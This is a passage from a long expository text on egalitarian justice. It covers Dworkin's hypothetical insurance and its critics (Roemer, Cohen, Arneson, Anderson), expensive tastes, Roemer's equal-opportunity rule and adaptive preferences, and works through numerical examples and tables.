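In the table, disability costs money. The economist John Roemer pointed out in 1985 that if disability instead makes money less useful, the insurance can transfer money from disabled to able-bodied people. Suppose a person gets a utility of 2√m from m units of money if able-bodied, and only √m if disabled. Each of the three again has 40 units and a one-in-three risk of disability, and maximizes expected utility. An extra unit then adds twice as much utility to an able-bodied person with 40 units as to a disabled one. All three would therefore agree to give up money if disabled in return for more if able-bodied.

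They would stop when an extra unit added the same utility in both cases, which happens when the disabled person has a quarter as much money as each of the others. Out of 120 units, the disabled person gets 13.3 and the other two get 53.3 each. Their utilities are 3.7 and 14.6, compared with 6.3 and 12.6 under equal division. A utilitarian would choose the same division, for the same reason that the pleasure-wizard got four times as much as the disabled person in Sen's case. When everyone faces the same risks, maximising one's own expected utility gives the same result as maximising the sum. Fleurbaey proves a general version of this for ideal insurance markets. He concludes that these markets deal well with fire and theft if the goods are replaceable, but that nobody should rely on them for injuries.

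In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) work out a slightly different case, in which a disabled man, Bob, gets only as much from 100 units of money as a healthy woman, Andrea, gets from 50. The result depends on how much people dislike risk. Bob would need two thirds of the total money to be as well off as Andrea.

| Utility | Bob's share of the total |
|---|---|
| √w (mild dislike of risk) | one third |
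| log w | one half |
| −1/w (strong dislike of risk) | about 59 per cent |

Roemer and Trannoy object that compensation for Bob should not depend on people being risk-averse enough. They also argue that people cannot choose an insurance policy without comparing how well off they would be as Andrea and as Bob. If so, Dworkin's insurance scheme depends on the comparisons of welfare that a theory of resources was supposed to avoid.

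According to Roemer and Trannoy, Dworkin replied to this example at a conference in Halifax in 1985 that he would not use the insurance device where it gave a "pathological" result. They consider this unworkable because nobody can say in advance which cases those are. The reply also suggests that he was judging the results by some other standard of fair compensation. His later writing offers a better answer, which is that prudent people would insure for a decent standard of living. Somebody who cares first about avoiding destitution would not agree to live on 13.3 units in return for luxuries if they were more fortunate. This seems a realistic account of why people buy insurance, but such insurance protects Bob only up to the decent standard and does not make his share equal to Andrea's.

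How serious the problem is in practice depends on the disability. Someone who needs a wheelchair or a paid reader has more use for money than other people do, so the customers would buy insurance that gives more money to people with that disability, as Dworkin wanted. Someone in constant pain may get little from anything money can buy. Such a person seems to have the stronger claim to help, but expected-utility maximisers would choose insurance that leaves them with less than an equal share.

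Fleurbaey thinks the problem arises because Dworkin makes the comparison before the outcome is known, when the policy looks good to everybody. An evaluator who already knew that Ada was disabled would see no reason to honour a bet that served other people's interests at her expense. People who buy real insurance at least live for a time with the prospects they chose, but nobody gets that benefit from a hypothetical choice made before birth. Williams defends Dworkin in his half of *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, an exchange with Otsuka. Theorists who give priority to the worse off find it hard to say how much help justice requires without imposing unreasonable burdens on others or relying on bare intuition. Williams thinks hypothetical insurance can do better, because people choosing their own cover have to weigh the benefit against the price.

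### Does equality of resources mean equality of welfare?

Roemer also argued, in *Equality of Talent*, that the only coherent conception of equal resources is equal welfare. He then supported this claim with a theorem in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (1986). He listed conditions that any rule for equalising resources should satisfy in every possible economy, and proved that the only rule satisfying all of them gives everyone the same utility.

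Suppose, for example, that Andrea gets a utility of 2√c from c units of corn and Bob gets √c. They differ because Andrea has 4 units of endorphins, the body's natural painkillers, and Bob has 1. Both have the same utility function, √(c × e), where e is the amount of endorphins. Two people with the same utility function have equal claims, so a resource egalitarian should give them equally good bundles of corn and endorphins. If there are 100 units of corn, Andrea should get 20 and Bob 80, which brings both to a utility of 8.9. Roemer's consistency condition then requires the same division of corn in any economy where corn gives two people these same utilities, even if endorphins are not on the list of goods. Any difference in utility could be described in a similar way as a difference in some hidden resource.

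The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, objected to the last step because the condition also applies when no hidden resource exists. The people in the second economy might differ because of their religion or their interests, and the condition would still require the division that suits Andrea and Bob. The natural reason for accepting so broad a condition is the belief that utility contains everything relevant to justice. Anyone who believes this is already a welfarist, so the theorem should not trouble a defender of resources.

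Scanlon agrees with Roemer that the theory has to specify which goods are resources. He thinks people with very different aims can justify a list by appealing to interests they share, such as food, shelter and education. For instance, everyone has an interest in being free to practise a religion or none. If that freedom is fairly distributed, a person whose faith is particularly burdensome has no claim to compensation, and many believers would find an offer of it strange. Scanlon's list would need a defence in public argument, as Nussbaum's does, so he avoids Roemer's conclusion but reopens the disagreement about what belongs on the list.

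### The slavery of the talented

Talents are also unequally distributed by luck, and the survivors could put them in the auction along with the land. Dworkin rejected this. In *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, Brown (2010) examines Dworkin's example of Adrian, who can farm much more productively than Claude. Other people would bid a lot for Adrian's labour, so he would have to outbid them to own his own time and would have few shells left for anything else.

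Suppose Adrian can produce 20 units of food an hour and Claude 5. Each has 10 hours and wants to spend half his budget on free time and half on food. Adrian's time is worth 200 units of food and Claude's 50, so if all of it is auctioned, each can spend 125.

| Arrangement | Adrian | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns his own labour | 5 free hours, 100 food | 5 free hours, 25 food |
| Everyone's labour is in the auction | 3.1 free hours, 62.5 food | 10 free hours, 75 food |
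| Adrian pays Claude 33.3 | 4.2 free hours, 83.3 food | 8.3 free hours, 41.7 food |

If both keep their own labour, Claude envies Adrian. If the auction includes their labour, Adrian works almost seven hours and eats less than Claude, who does not work at all. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented, and rejected it because Adrian would envy Claude. In the 1970s, Varian had considered both options, giving people equal shares of goods alone or equal shares of everyone's labour as well. An intermediate payment removes the envy here, but only because the two men have the same tastes. When people differ in both tastes and talents, there may be no efficient division that passes the envy test.

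The philosopher Richard Arneson (1989) describes the same problem as one of expensive tastes. Everyone wants control over their own time, but if talent counts as a shared resource, this taste costs the talented far more than it costs others. A talented person would then be less able to carry out her plans than a less talented person who is otherwise like her.

*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes Dworkin's reason for leaving labour out. It argues that he did not describe the labour auction fully enough to show that the talented would be enslaved or would envy others, and that his departure from the envy test leaves an inequality which egalitarians cannot justify. The details matter, because Adrian is much better off if he owes a sum of money and can choose how to earn it than if the winning bidder can send him to the fields. But even if he can choose,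 he cannot afford to write poetry all day, while Claude can. Brown thinks Dworkin's deeper reason is that a government which shows equal concern for its citizens must leave them enough liberty to decide how to live.

### From insurance to taxes

Dworkin dealt with talent through insurance, as he had dealt with disability. The survivors know their own tastes and ambitions but not what their talents will earn, and they can insure against being unable to earn a chosen income. They would be unwise to insure for a very high income at a fixed premium. Suppose a survivor buys such a policy for 50 units and turns out to have a film star's talents. She could earn 100 units acting but would rather be a mechanic and earn 40. She has to act in films full time to pay the premium. According to Brown, the legal scholar Daniel Markovits calculated that even insuring for the average income would carry this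 risk.

Dworkin therefore expected people to prefer a premium that takes a rising share of their actual earnings. The film star might pay 50 units if she acted but only 4 if she worked as a mechanic. A government that copied this policy would have a fairly steep progressive income tax. Robert Nozick had charged that taxing earnings is like forced labour, and Dworkin could answer that people would have agreed to such premiums on equal terms. Dworkin thought the cover would be well above British and American benefits and minimum wages at the time, though below the average income.

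Dworkin's rule for payments is stricter. The insurer makes up the difference between the insured income and what a person can earn, and claimants must prove that they cannot earn more. Brown objects that this limits the freedom of people with modest talents. In his example, two islanders insure for a decent income, set at the 30th percentile. Jane could earn far more than that, so she can choose an easier job or work part time, pay a lower rate of tax and still live decently. John can earn exactly the insured income if he works as hard as he can. If he takes a less tiring job, he falls below a decent standard and receives nothing, because he could have earned more.

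Brown argues that many islanders would pay extra for a policy based on actual earnings, to keep some choice of occupation and avoid having to prove their lack of ability. Dworkin allowed in 1981 that a government might use such a scheme as a second-best option to protect privacy or lower costs. When Brown presented his examples at a symposium in 2001, Dworkin replied that if people would on average prefer the earnings-based policy, then equality of resources requires it. He had said the same about the level of cover, and accepted that his argument would require radical redistribution if he had underestimated how much people would buy.

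These concessions are consistent with the theory, but they leave a government with little definite guidance. The same imaginary market can be used to defend both a strict system that requires claimants to look for work and Brown's generous one, and no survey or sales record can show what people would have bought if they had not known their own talents.

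## Expensive tastes and responsibility, from 1981

Dworkin's hypothetical insurance compensates people for disabilities and low earning power, but he thought society owes hardly anyone compensation for an expensive taste. Suppose the town has already paid for Ada's transport out of other funds, so only Ben's tastes are in dispute. On Dworkin's view, Ada, Ben and Cleo should each get 40 of the 120 units of money, whereas making them equally satisfied would take 60 for Ben and 30 for each of the others. Whether Ben has a good claim to the extra 20 depends partly on how responsible people are for what they want.

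### Louis and the epicure

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagined a society that has achieved equal welfare. One member, Louis, deliberately acquires a taste for old claret and plovers' eggs because he thinks it will make his life better. He now needs more money than other people to reach an ordinary level of welfare, so if the society still aims at equal welfare, it has to give him extra money.

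Ben would be in the same position if he had once been like Cleo and had then trained himself to get half as much satisfaction from his money. Before the training, 40 units each would have given all three a satisfaction of 40. Afterwards, equal satisfaction requires the other two to give him 10 units each, for a taste he need not have acquired. Dworkin expected even egalitarians to reject this transfer. He thought the mere fact of Louis's choice did not explain why, and that the explanation had to rely on an idea of fair shares that does not refer to welfare.

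Rawls compared a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He denied that the second should have a higher income. He argued that citizens help form their own aims, and that a society that distributes primary goods relies on their ability to take responsibility for those aims. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted their wants to the income they could expect, and he thought it would be unfair to give them less in order to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

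Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, found it hard to reconcile Rawls's view that people are responsible for their expensive tastes with his view of effort. Rawls opposed rewarding effort because people's willingness to try depends partly on their abilities and opportunities, and nobody can separate the part that deserves credit from the part that is luck. People are also only partly responsible for their tastes, so it is not clear why they should bear the full penalty for expensive ones when partial responsibility for effort earns no reward.

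Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, distinguishes several meanings of the claim that people are responsible for their preferences. It could mean that their preferences arose entirely from things they controlled, which is never true. It could also mean that they could change their preferences now, with some sacrifice. That is often true, but it does not rule out compensation, because someone with an unlucky taste may still need help until they have changed it. Lastly, it could mean that people regard their preferences as their own, which is also compatible with compensation. Arneson imagines two equally poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses a cheap cactus drink. If the price of peyote soars, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

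### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson agreed with Dworkin about Louis but thought Dworkin had confused two questions. One is whether to measure people's resources or their welfare, and the other is whether to equalise what people end up with or what they had the opportunity to get. Louis had the same opportunity for welfare as everybody else and used some of it up, so a welfarist can refuse to compensate him. The same goes for someone who loses a fair bet, or who neglects her own interests in order to save the whales. These people have done nothing wrong, but they cannot ask others to make up the difference.

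Arneson defines welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful thought with full information. He makes an exception for tastes that people cannot change. Someone might prefer poetry to cheap wine after ideal reflection, but if their taste for wine is too fixed to change, a friend who wants to make them happy should probably bring the wine. If Ben's taste is equally fixed, satisfying it counts toward his welfare.

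To define equal opportunity, Arneson pictures each person at the start of adult life with a decision tree. Each choice leads to possible outcomes, with known probabilities, and each outcome leads to further choices, until the tree contains every life the person could lead. Two trees are equivalent if the best course of action in each has the same expected welfare, the second-best courses also match, and so on.

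Suppose Mia can train as a nurse, with an even chance of welfare of 80 or 40, or join a band, with an expected welfare of 30. Noor can expect 60 as a carpenter or 10 as a sculptor. Their best options both have an expected welfare of 60, but their decision trees are not equivalent because Noor loses more by choosing badly. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson restated his idea using only prudent choices, and on that simpler test Mia and Noor have equal opportunity. The original test seems better, since it is hard to see Noor's misfortune as entirely her own doing when Mia would have lost much less by the same mistake.

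Equivalent trees are not enough if people differ in their ability to use them. The prudent choice may require a calculation that one person finds easy and another cannot do, or the willpower to resist a temptation. Arneson therefore requires "effectively equivalent" options. People with the same abilities must have equivalent options, and those who choose less well must have options that are better by just enough to compensate, unless they are to blame for choosing less well. Guardrails at cliff edges, compulsory pension savings or even bans on dangerous drugs could provide some of this compensation.

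Arneson originally claimed that any remaining inequality would be due to things within each person's control. He withdrew this in 1995, because lightning may strike one of two equally prudent people. Brian Barry had suggested a more elaborate case, in which nurses in a very unequal society have secretly switched newborn babies at random for years. Every baby then has the same prospects at birth, but nobody would conclude that the society is just. Arneson described a stricter version of his principle, under which everyone who is as prudent as one could reasonably expect ends up with the same welfare. But if two people freely gamble with each other and one wins, the result violates the strict version, and he did not settle which version is better. Dworkin's option luck raises the same difficulty.

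### The man whose arms hurt

Cohen accepted this answer to Louis, but he thought that even opportunity for welfare is too narrow a measure. Like Sen, he thought that a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair has a claim to help however cheerful he is. His example of such cheerfulness is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tiny Tim's disposition also gives him plenty of opportunity for happiness, so the example counts against Arneson's proposal as well as against equal welfare. Arneson replied in his postscript that it counts only against measuring welfare by a person's own attitudes, not against broader accounts of well-being.

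The same man can move his arms better than most people can, but afterwards he has severe muscle pain. An expensive medicine prevents it, and Cohen is sure that egalitarians would pay for that too. They could not be compensating him for a lack of resources, because his arms work. A defender of equal resources might say that he lacks the ability to move his arms without pain. Cohen answers that anyone who has to mention the pain to explain the claim is concerned about welfare. He gives the everyday example of help with heating bills, which poor people need both because being cold is unpleasant and because it stops them doing things.

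Dworkin might reply that people would insure against such pain. He suggested something similar to Cohen about gloomy people, who are neither short of resources nor pursuing an expensive aim. Cohen thought the suggestion had some appeal, but for a reason that does not help Dworkin. People insure against bad luck, so the test separates luck from choice, whereas Dworkin wanted to separate a person's powers and possessions from their preferences. If people would insure against gloom, they might also insure against ending up with expensive tastes.

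Cohen therefore proposed "equal access to advantage". Advantage includes both resources and welfare, and he says "access" because a person can have an opportunity but lack the strength or ability to take it. To decide whether justice requires compensation, an egalitarian should ask whether the person could have avoided the disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. Someone who could have avoided it has no claim. Someone who could not have avoided it but can now overcome it can ask for help with the cost of doing so, unless compensation would be cheaper. On this view, the important distinction is between choice and luck, and it applies to resources as well as tastes, so a person who recklessly neglected their talents has no better claim than Louis.

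In another of Cohen's examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford. Paul dislikes fishing and could not have helped disliking it. Their situation passes Dworkin's envy test, because Paul could buy Fred's fishing gear if he wanted it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. He supposes that fishing is cheaper only because more people do it, so manufacturers can produce the equipment on a larger scale. Dworkin would compensate a man who cannot find satisfying work because few people want what he can produce, and Cohen finds it absurd not to treat leisure the same way.

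Dowding points out in *Externalism, Expensive Tastes and Equality* that Dworkin and Sen use expensive tastes to argue against welfare as a measure of equality, while Cohen and Sen use them to argue against resources. Cohen thought that Dworkin's real concern had always been choice, which is plausible, at least for Dworkin's later work. According to *Prospect*'s review of *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin wanted people's fates to depend on their choices and not on their economic background, sex, race or handicaps.

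Cohen could not say how to combine resources and welfare, which leaves him with an index problem like the one Rawls faced. The problem matters in his case of Jude, who once needed only 20 units of money to be as satisfied as other people are with 40. After reading Hemingway, Jude develops a taste for bullfights and needs 30. On Arneson's principle he should stay at 20, because he could have kept his cheaper tastes. Dworkin sees no reason to give him less than 40. Cohen thinks it fair to give him 30, since he would still have less money than the others and no more welfare, but admits that this answer relies on the part of his theory he trusts least.

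### What Ben should get

If satisfaction is the only thing at stake, and Ben could not help acquiring his taste and cannot lose it, Arneson and Cohen would both let him have the 60 units. If he acquired it in the way Louis did, he gets 40 units and has a satisfaction of 20. If he could not help acquiring it but a course costing 12 units would rid him of it, the town should pay for the course and divide the remaining 108 units equally. Ben then receives 48 units, counting the course, and all three have a satisfaction of 36, compared with 30 each if the town compensated him instead. In this example, the course is the better remedy as long as it costs less than 30 units.

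Ben may not want to be cured of his expensive taste, and Dworkin thought this was decisive. He was willing to treat a taste as a handicap if it is a craving the person wishes they did not have. But he thought people cannot treat a taste they identify with as a misfortune, because it is part of who they are. Cohen objected that a person may be glad of a taste and still regret that it is expensive. Someone who loves the music of Alban Berg does not love it because concerts are expensive. So Cohen thought a society might be right to subsidise concerts even for people who had refused a free course that would have taught them to like something cheaper.

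Cohen made one concession in response to Scanlon's point about burdensome religions. A believer who feels guilty because of his religion usually did not choose that religion, but he thinks he ought to feel guilty. Cohen decided that society should compensate people only for disadvantages they did not choose and would choose not to have. This excludes the guilt, which is intrinsic to the belief, but not the cost of a pilgrimage, which the believer would gladly avoid. If a religion required a monument because monuments are expensive, the builder would have no claim to compensation. Ben would likewise get nothing extra if he liked champagne because it was expensive.

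Scanlon also doubted that the origin of a taste matters at all. He thought expensive tastes lack a strong claim because most are peripheral to what people need, whether or not anyone chose them. Cohen answered with an example of two people who have the same expensive interest and cannot get rid of it. One decided to take it up, knowing the cost, while the other acquired it without realizing. He thought people might help the first out of charity, but the second had a claim in justice.

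### Judgemental tastes

Cohen changed his mind about chosen tastes in "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004), which Knight examines in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009). He first clarified that people lose their claim to compensation only if they are responsible for the expense of their taste, not merely for having it. In Knight's example, Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and Harry gets 10 from a hamburger. When Steve cultivated his taste, both cost £2, so £10 would have bought either of them 50 units. The price of a steak has since risen to £10, which Steve could not have foreseen, so he can now get only 10 units. Cohen thinks Steve is owed compensation for the price of his taste, even though he chose the taste.

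Cohen then distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgemental tastes, which rest on a belief that the thing is valuable. He no longer thought people should pay for a judgemental taste merely because they chose to develop it. They developed it because they thought it worthwhile, and asking them to do without it means asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Dworkin had refused to compensate people for tastes they endorse, but Cohen now gave that endorsement as a reason for compensation. The table shows what each would give Ben if only satisfaction and his tastes are at stake.

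| Ben's taste | Dworkin | Arneson, and Cohen in 1989 | Cohen in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on a whim, knowing the cost | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Chosen because he thinks it worth having, knowing the cost | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Not chosen, cannot be lost, and he values it | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Not chosen, cannot be lost, and he wishes he could lose it | whatever people would insure for | 60 | 60 |

Followers of Dworkin defend the second and third rows by asking whether Ben sees himself as worse off than Cleo, all things considered. Someone who loves opera usually thinks it makes her life richer and does not wish that she loved only pop songs. It would be strange for her to claim compensation from people whose lives she considers poorer. This is a good argument against compensating an opera lover who can afford to go sometimes. It is weaker if she can never go, because she may reasonably think that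 people who can hear the music they love are better off than she is, even though she would not swap tastes with them.

Dworkin also argued that Cohen's position collapses into equal welfare. Louis trains himself to like claret because he already wants a refined life, and he did not choose to want that. If every chosen taste depends on an earlier one that nobody chose, then no taste is chosen, and everyone with an expensive taste has a claim to compensation. Arneson had accepted that equal opportunity for welfare would amount to equal welfare if people never had free choice. Cohen replied that even then the two principles would differ, though they would require the same payments. In 1989 he had said that egalitarians might be deeply involved in the problem of free will. But he also pointed out that choices can be more or less free, so people who knew more about the consequences, for example,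 have less to complain about.

Knight reaches a similar conclusion to Dworkin by a different route. Cohen can refuse people compensation only for tastes they chose without any judgement of value. But a person who tries Diet Coke usually has some reason, even if it is only curiosity or a belief in being spontaneous. Even someone who makes decisions by rolling dice has judged that to be a good way to live. It is hard to see why Cohen should excuse people who follow a judgement about music but not people who follow a judgement about trying new things. If he excuses them all, almost everyone with an expensive taste will be compensated. Cohen also hinted that snobs should get nothing, which puzzled Knight and Dworkin because snobs act on their values too.

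Knight suggests returning to Cohen's earlier view and allowing that a strong conviction may reduce a person's responsibility for what they choose. Ben might get nearly 60 if he would have found it very painful to resist his taste, but not much more than 40 if he could easily have resisted it. This seems a sensible compromise, though nobody could calculate the figure.

### Roemer's method

An official cannot discover how free each person's choices were, so Roemer proposed a way of equalising opportunities that needs only facts about groups. The evaluator lists the circumstances for which people are not responsible, such as their parents' education, and sorts people with the same circumstances into "types". Everything else that affects their results counts as effort. Roemer and Trannoy survey the economic literature that followed.

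Circumstances also affect how much effort people make. Suppose the median pupil whose parents left school early studies two hours a week, while the median pupil with highly educated parents studies four. If we compared their hours directly, we would blame the first group for growing up in homes where studying is harder. Roemer instead measures people's effort by their rank among others with the same circumstances. The two median pupils count as having tried equally hard, so under equal opportunity they should do equally well.

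Complete equality at every rank may be impossible, or possible only by making everybody worse off. Roemer's rule is therefore to take the result of the type that does worst at each rank, average these results over all ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average. If v(t, r) is the result for type t at rank r, the rule maximises the average over r of the minimum over t of v(t, r).

The following table gives invented figures for pupils' later incomes under three ways of dividing a school budget. Type 1 pupils have parents with little education, and type 2 pupils have highly educated parents. Each type has equal numbers of pupils at low, middle and high ranks of effort.

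| Policy | Type 1 (low / middle / high) | Type 2 (low / middle / high) | Average of the lower results | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending per pupil | 10 / 20 / 30 | 25 / 40 / 55 | 20 | 30 |
| More for type 1 | 16 / 26 / 36 | 20 / 32 / 44 | 26 | 29 |
| Much more for type 1 | 22 / 30 / 38 | 14 / 24 / 34 | 24 | 27 |

Equal spending gives the highest average income, but Roemer's rule selects the second policy. The third policy goes too far, because type 2 does worse at every rank. The second policy still leaves unjust gaps of 4, 6 and 8 units between the types. Roemer attributes the gap between 16 and 36 within type 1 to effort, so that gap is not unjust.

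Economists can use the same sorting to estimate how much inequality is due to unequal opportunity by calculating the share of income variation that lies between types. In this example, the share is 48 per cent under equal spending and 10 per cent under the second policy. If a survey leaves out a circumstance such as neighbourhood quality, the income differences due to that circumstance are counted as effort, so an estimate based on a few circumstances will usually be too low. Good and bad luck later in life is also counted as effort, which is the same problem as in Arneson's lightning case.

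Deciding what counts as a circumstance is partly a moral judgement. Roemer and Trannoy recall that Arthur Jensen (1969) and Richard Herrnstein (1971) attributed most inequality to differences in intelligence, which led to a dispute about how much equalising opportunities, for instance through extra teaching for poor children, could affect incomes. But children do not choose how intelligent they are. If intelligence is a circumstance, its effect on income is a reason for more compensation under Roemer's rule, even if that compensation has to take some form other than teaching. A similar problem arises with age. Stanford's *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare* gives the example of children who would rather play than work hard at school, and who do not seem responsible for this choice until a certain age.

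### Equality as a relationship

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked theories that compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices, which she called "luck egalitarianism". One objection is that under these theories, a careless, uninsured driver who is badly injured in a crash he caused appears to have no claim to treatment, because his injury results from his own choices. People who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives would also have no claim to compensation, since they could have kept their jobs.

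Anderson also objected to how these theories treat the people they do help. Her complaint resembles Pogge's about capability theorists, but she adds that compensating people for being untalented or unattractive expresses pity. She thought egalitarians should aim at a society in which nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. She would guarantee everybody, whatever their past choices, the capabilities they need to take part as equals. Samuel Scheffler developed a similar view in 2003, arguing that equality is an ideal for relations between people and that the distinction between choice and luck matters less than luck egalitarians think.

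Luck egalitarians can reply that they were describing only one value. Cohen says that people should be equal in access to advantage, subject to limits imposed by other values, such as the need to avoid intolerably intrusive questioning. In his postscript Arneson says that equality should sometimes lose to other values. He also finds it plausible that justice requires giving extra weight to benefits for the badly off and for the deserving. On that view, the injured driver should get treatment, since he is about to lose almost everything and others would lose little by saving him. This answers the objection about the driver but gives responsibility a much smaller role.

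The carer's claim is harder for them to explain. She is not unlucky, and a rule that gives extra weight to the badly off would help her only because she is poor. But much of her complaint is that other people benefit from her unpaid work. Cohen could call this exploitation, which he wanted to eliminate along with bad luck, but he did not work out what eliminating it would require in her case.

Whether compensation expresses pity depends largely on what it is for. If a town pays for Ada's transport because everyone should be able to get about, she has no reason to feel insulted. Compensating someone for being gloomy or unattractive would be much more humiliating, and luck egalitarians would do better to leave such claims alone than to investigate them.

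Some of these theorists go further and deny that there was ever a single camp. According to David Miller, Cohen's emphasis on responsibility belongs only to his dispute with Dworkin and is not his considered view of justice. Albertsen, in *The Luck Egalitarianism of G.A. Cohen*, defends the usual reading of Cohen as a founder of luck egalitarianism.

Under Anderson's proposal, Ada would receive transport because she needs it to take part in society as an equal. Ben can take part without champagne, so he would get nothing for his taste, whether or not he chose it. If his taste is unchosen and incurable, this leaves him with half of Cleo's satisfaction through no fault of his own. Anderson can say that this does not make him Cleo's inferior, but Cohen would answer that it is still unfair.

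## Adaptive preferences, from 1983

Ben's tastes make him expensive to satisfy. Long deprivation can have the opposite effect, because people who cannot get something may stop wanting it. If an evaluator judges their position by satisfaction or preference fulfilment, it seems to improve even though their circumstances have not changed.

Suppose Ada was not always as content as she is now. When she first needed a wheelchair, she got only half as much satisfaction from money as Cleo. The town divides its 120 units to give all three equal satisfaction.

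| | Money (Ada / Ben / Cleo) | Satisfaction of each |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ada adapts | 48 / 48 / 24 | 24 |
| After Ada adapts | 30 / 60 / 30 | 30 |

Ada loses 18 units by adapting, and Ben and Cleo share them. On the town's measure all three are better off, although Ada still needs 30 units to get about and now has nothing left after that.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster asked why justice should be judged by whether people's wants are satisfied, when those wants may depend on what people think they can get. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he does not want them. But the only reason he does not want them is that he cannot have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster called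 such preferences adaptive, which gave the problem its name.

On his account, adaptation is a causal process that goes on behind the person's back. Other responses to a closed option can look the same from outside:

| Response | What happens | If the option opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The person unknowingly comes to want it less | The old want probably returns |
| Character planning | The person knows the limits and deliberately cultivates other wants | The new wants may well last |
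| Learning | The person finds out what the alternatives are like | The new preference stays |
| Resignation | The person still wants it but stops trying | The person takes it |

Elster did not object to character planning. Someone on a small salary who teaches herself to enjoy walking instead of skiing is directing her own life. But in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) goes through Elster's suggestions and shows that it is hard to say what separates her from the fox. Elster calls adaptation "purely causal", but deliberate planning has causes too. He also says that adaptation is unconscious, but most wants form unconsciously, including the desire for food, and nobody thinks that desire threatens autonomy.

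Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants all her desires to be obedient and therefore unconsciously suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes. A preference about her preferences causes the suppression, so this would count as character planning, though she seems less autonomous than a wife who resents washing them.

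Colburn proposes instead that a preference is suspect if its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has it. Hungry people can learn why they want food and go on wanting it, but the fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realised that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

### Deprivation without self-deception

Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this from Sen and Nussbaum's objection. They worry about people whose lives are going badly but whose wants no longer show it, such as Sen's contented disabled man. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen gives the examples of a beggar, a landless labourer, a domestic servant who works round the clock and a housewife reconciled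 to her fate.

These people need not be deceiving themselves. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, says that some may not know that society could change and others may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense to take pleasure in small mercies, and wanting only what seems possible prevents much disappointment. The servant might be able to explain exactly why she stopped hoping for a day off. She would then pass Colburn's test, but Sen would still say that she is overworked. The fox fails the test, although missing a snack does him little harm.

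How much an evaluator misses depends on whether a person's values have adapted along with her feelings. Sen observed in his lectures on the standard of living that a person can learn to be happy without something and still value it. If the servant still values rest, an evaluator will discover the deprivation by asking what she values instead of how she feels. If she has stopped valuing rest, the evaluator can discover the deprivation only from facts such as her hours and her health.

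In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum points out that the fox once wanted the grapes, whereas many deprived people have never wanted what they lack. She describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently did not think of it as unhealthy or feel angry about it. Their preferences would not count as adaptive under a test that requires a lost desire.

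Nussbaum also thinks that much adaptation is harmless. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are no worse off. Harmful adaptation may involve the same process, so she distinguishes the two by what the person has given up, using her list of ten capabilities to judge whether the loss is harmful.

Sen adds that adapted wants can make a deprivation worse as well as hide it. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over how to divide food, medical care and other goods. Someone who attaches little value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal, and everyone, including her, may regard the result as natural. Sen notes that India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 106 in Europe and North America. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures are strong evidence of neglect,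 but they do not show how much of it was caused by women's own perceptions.

Two studies he cites come closer to showing the mechanism. Maria Mies found that the lace makers of Narsapur, who worked at home but sold to the world market, saw their work as a spare-time supplement to their husbands' and could not bargain for a just wage. Zarina Bhatty found that most women in Allahabad's cigarette industry had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and clearly understood what their work meant for the family. The contrast suggests that recognised earnings change how women see their own claims, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

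### What surveys show

Sen's most striking evidence comes from a survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. When Sen left out definite illness, which is less a matter of perception, 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows called their health indifferent.

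Widows in rural Bengal were among the most deprived people in the country, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier than widowers. The figures do not show why they reported so little illness. Some may have believed they were well, and others may have known they were ill but seen no point in telling an investigator. Only the first group had adapted in the relevant sense, but both groups' answers would mislead an evaluator who relied on self-reports. Indian widows did not continue to report less illness than widowers, and in the National Sample Survey of 2004 the rate of illness was 13 per cent higher among older widows than among older widowers.

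In 2002 Sen made a similar comparison between Indian states. Kerala had the longest life expectancy and the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, where lives were short and medical services poor, had the lowest rate. People learn of more of their illnesses when they see doctors more often, and they have more illnesses when they live longer, so lower expectations in Bihar need not explain the whole difference. The difference is still a good reason not to allocate health spending by asking people how ill they feel.

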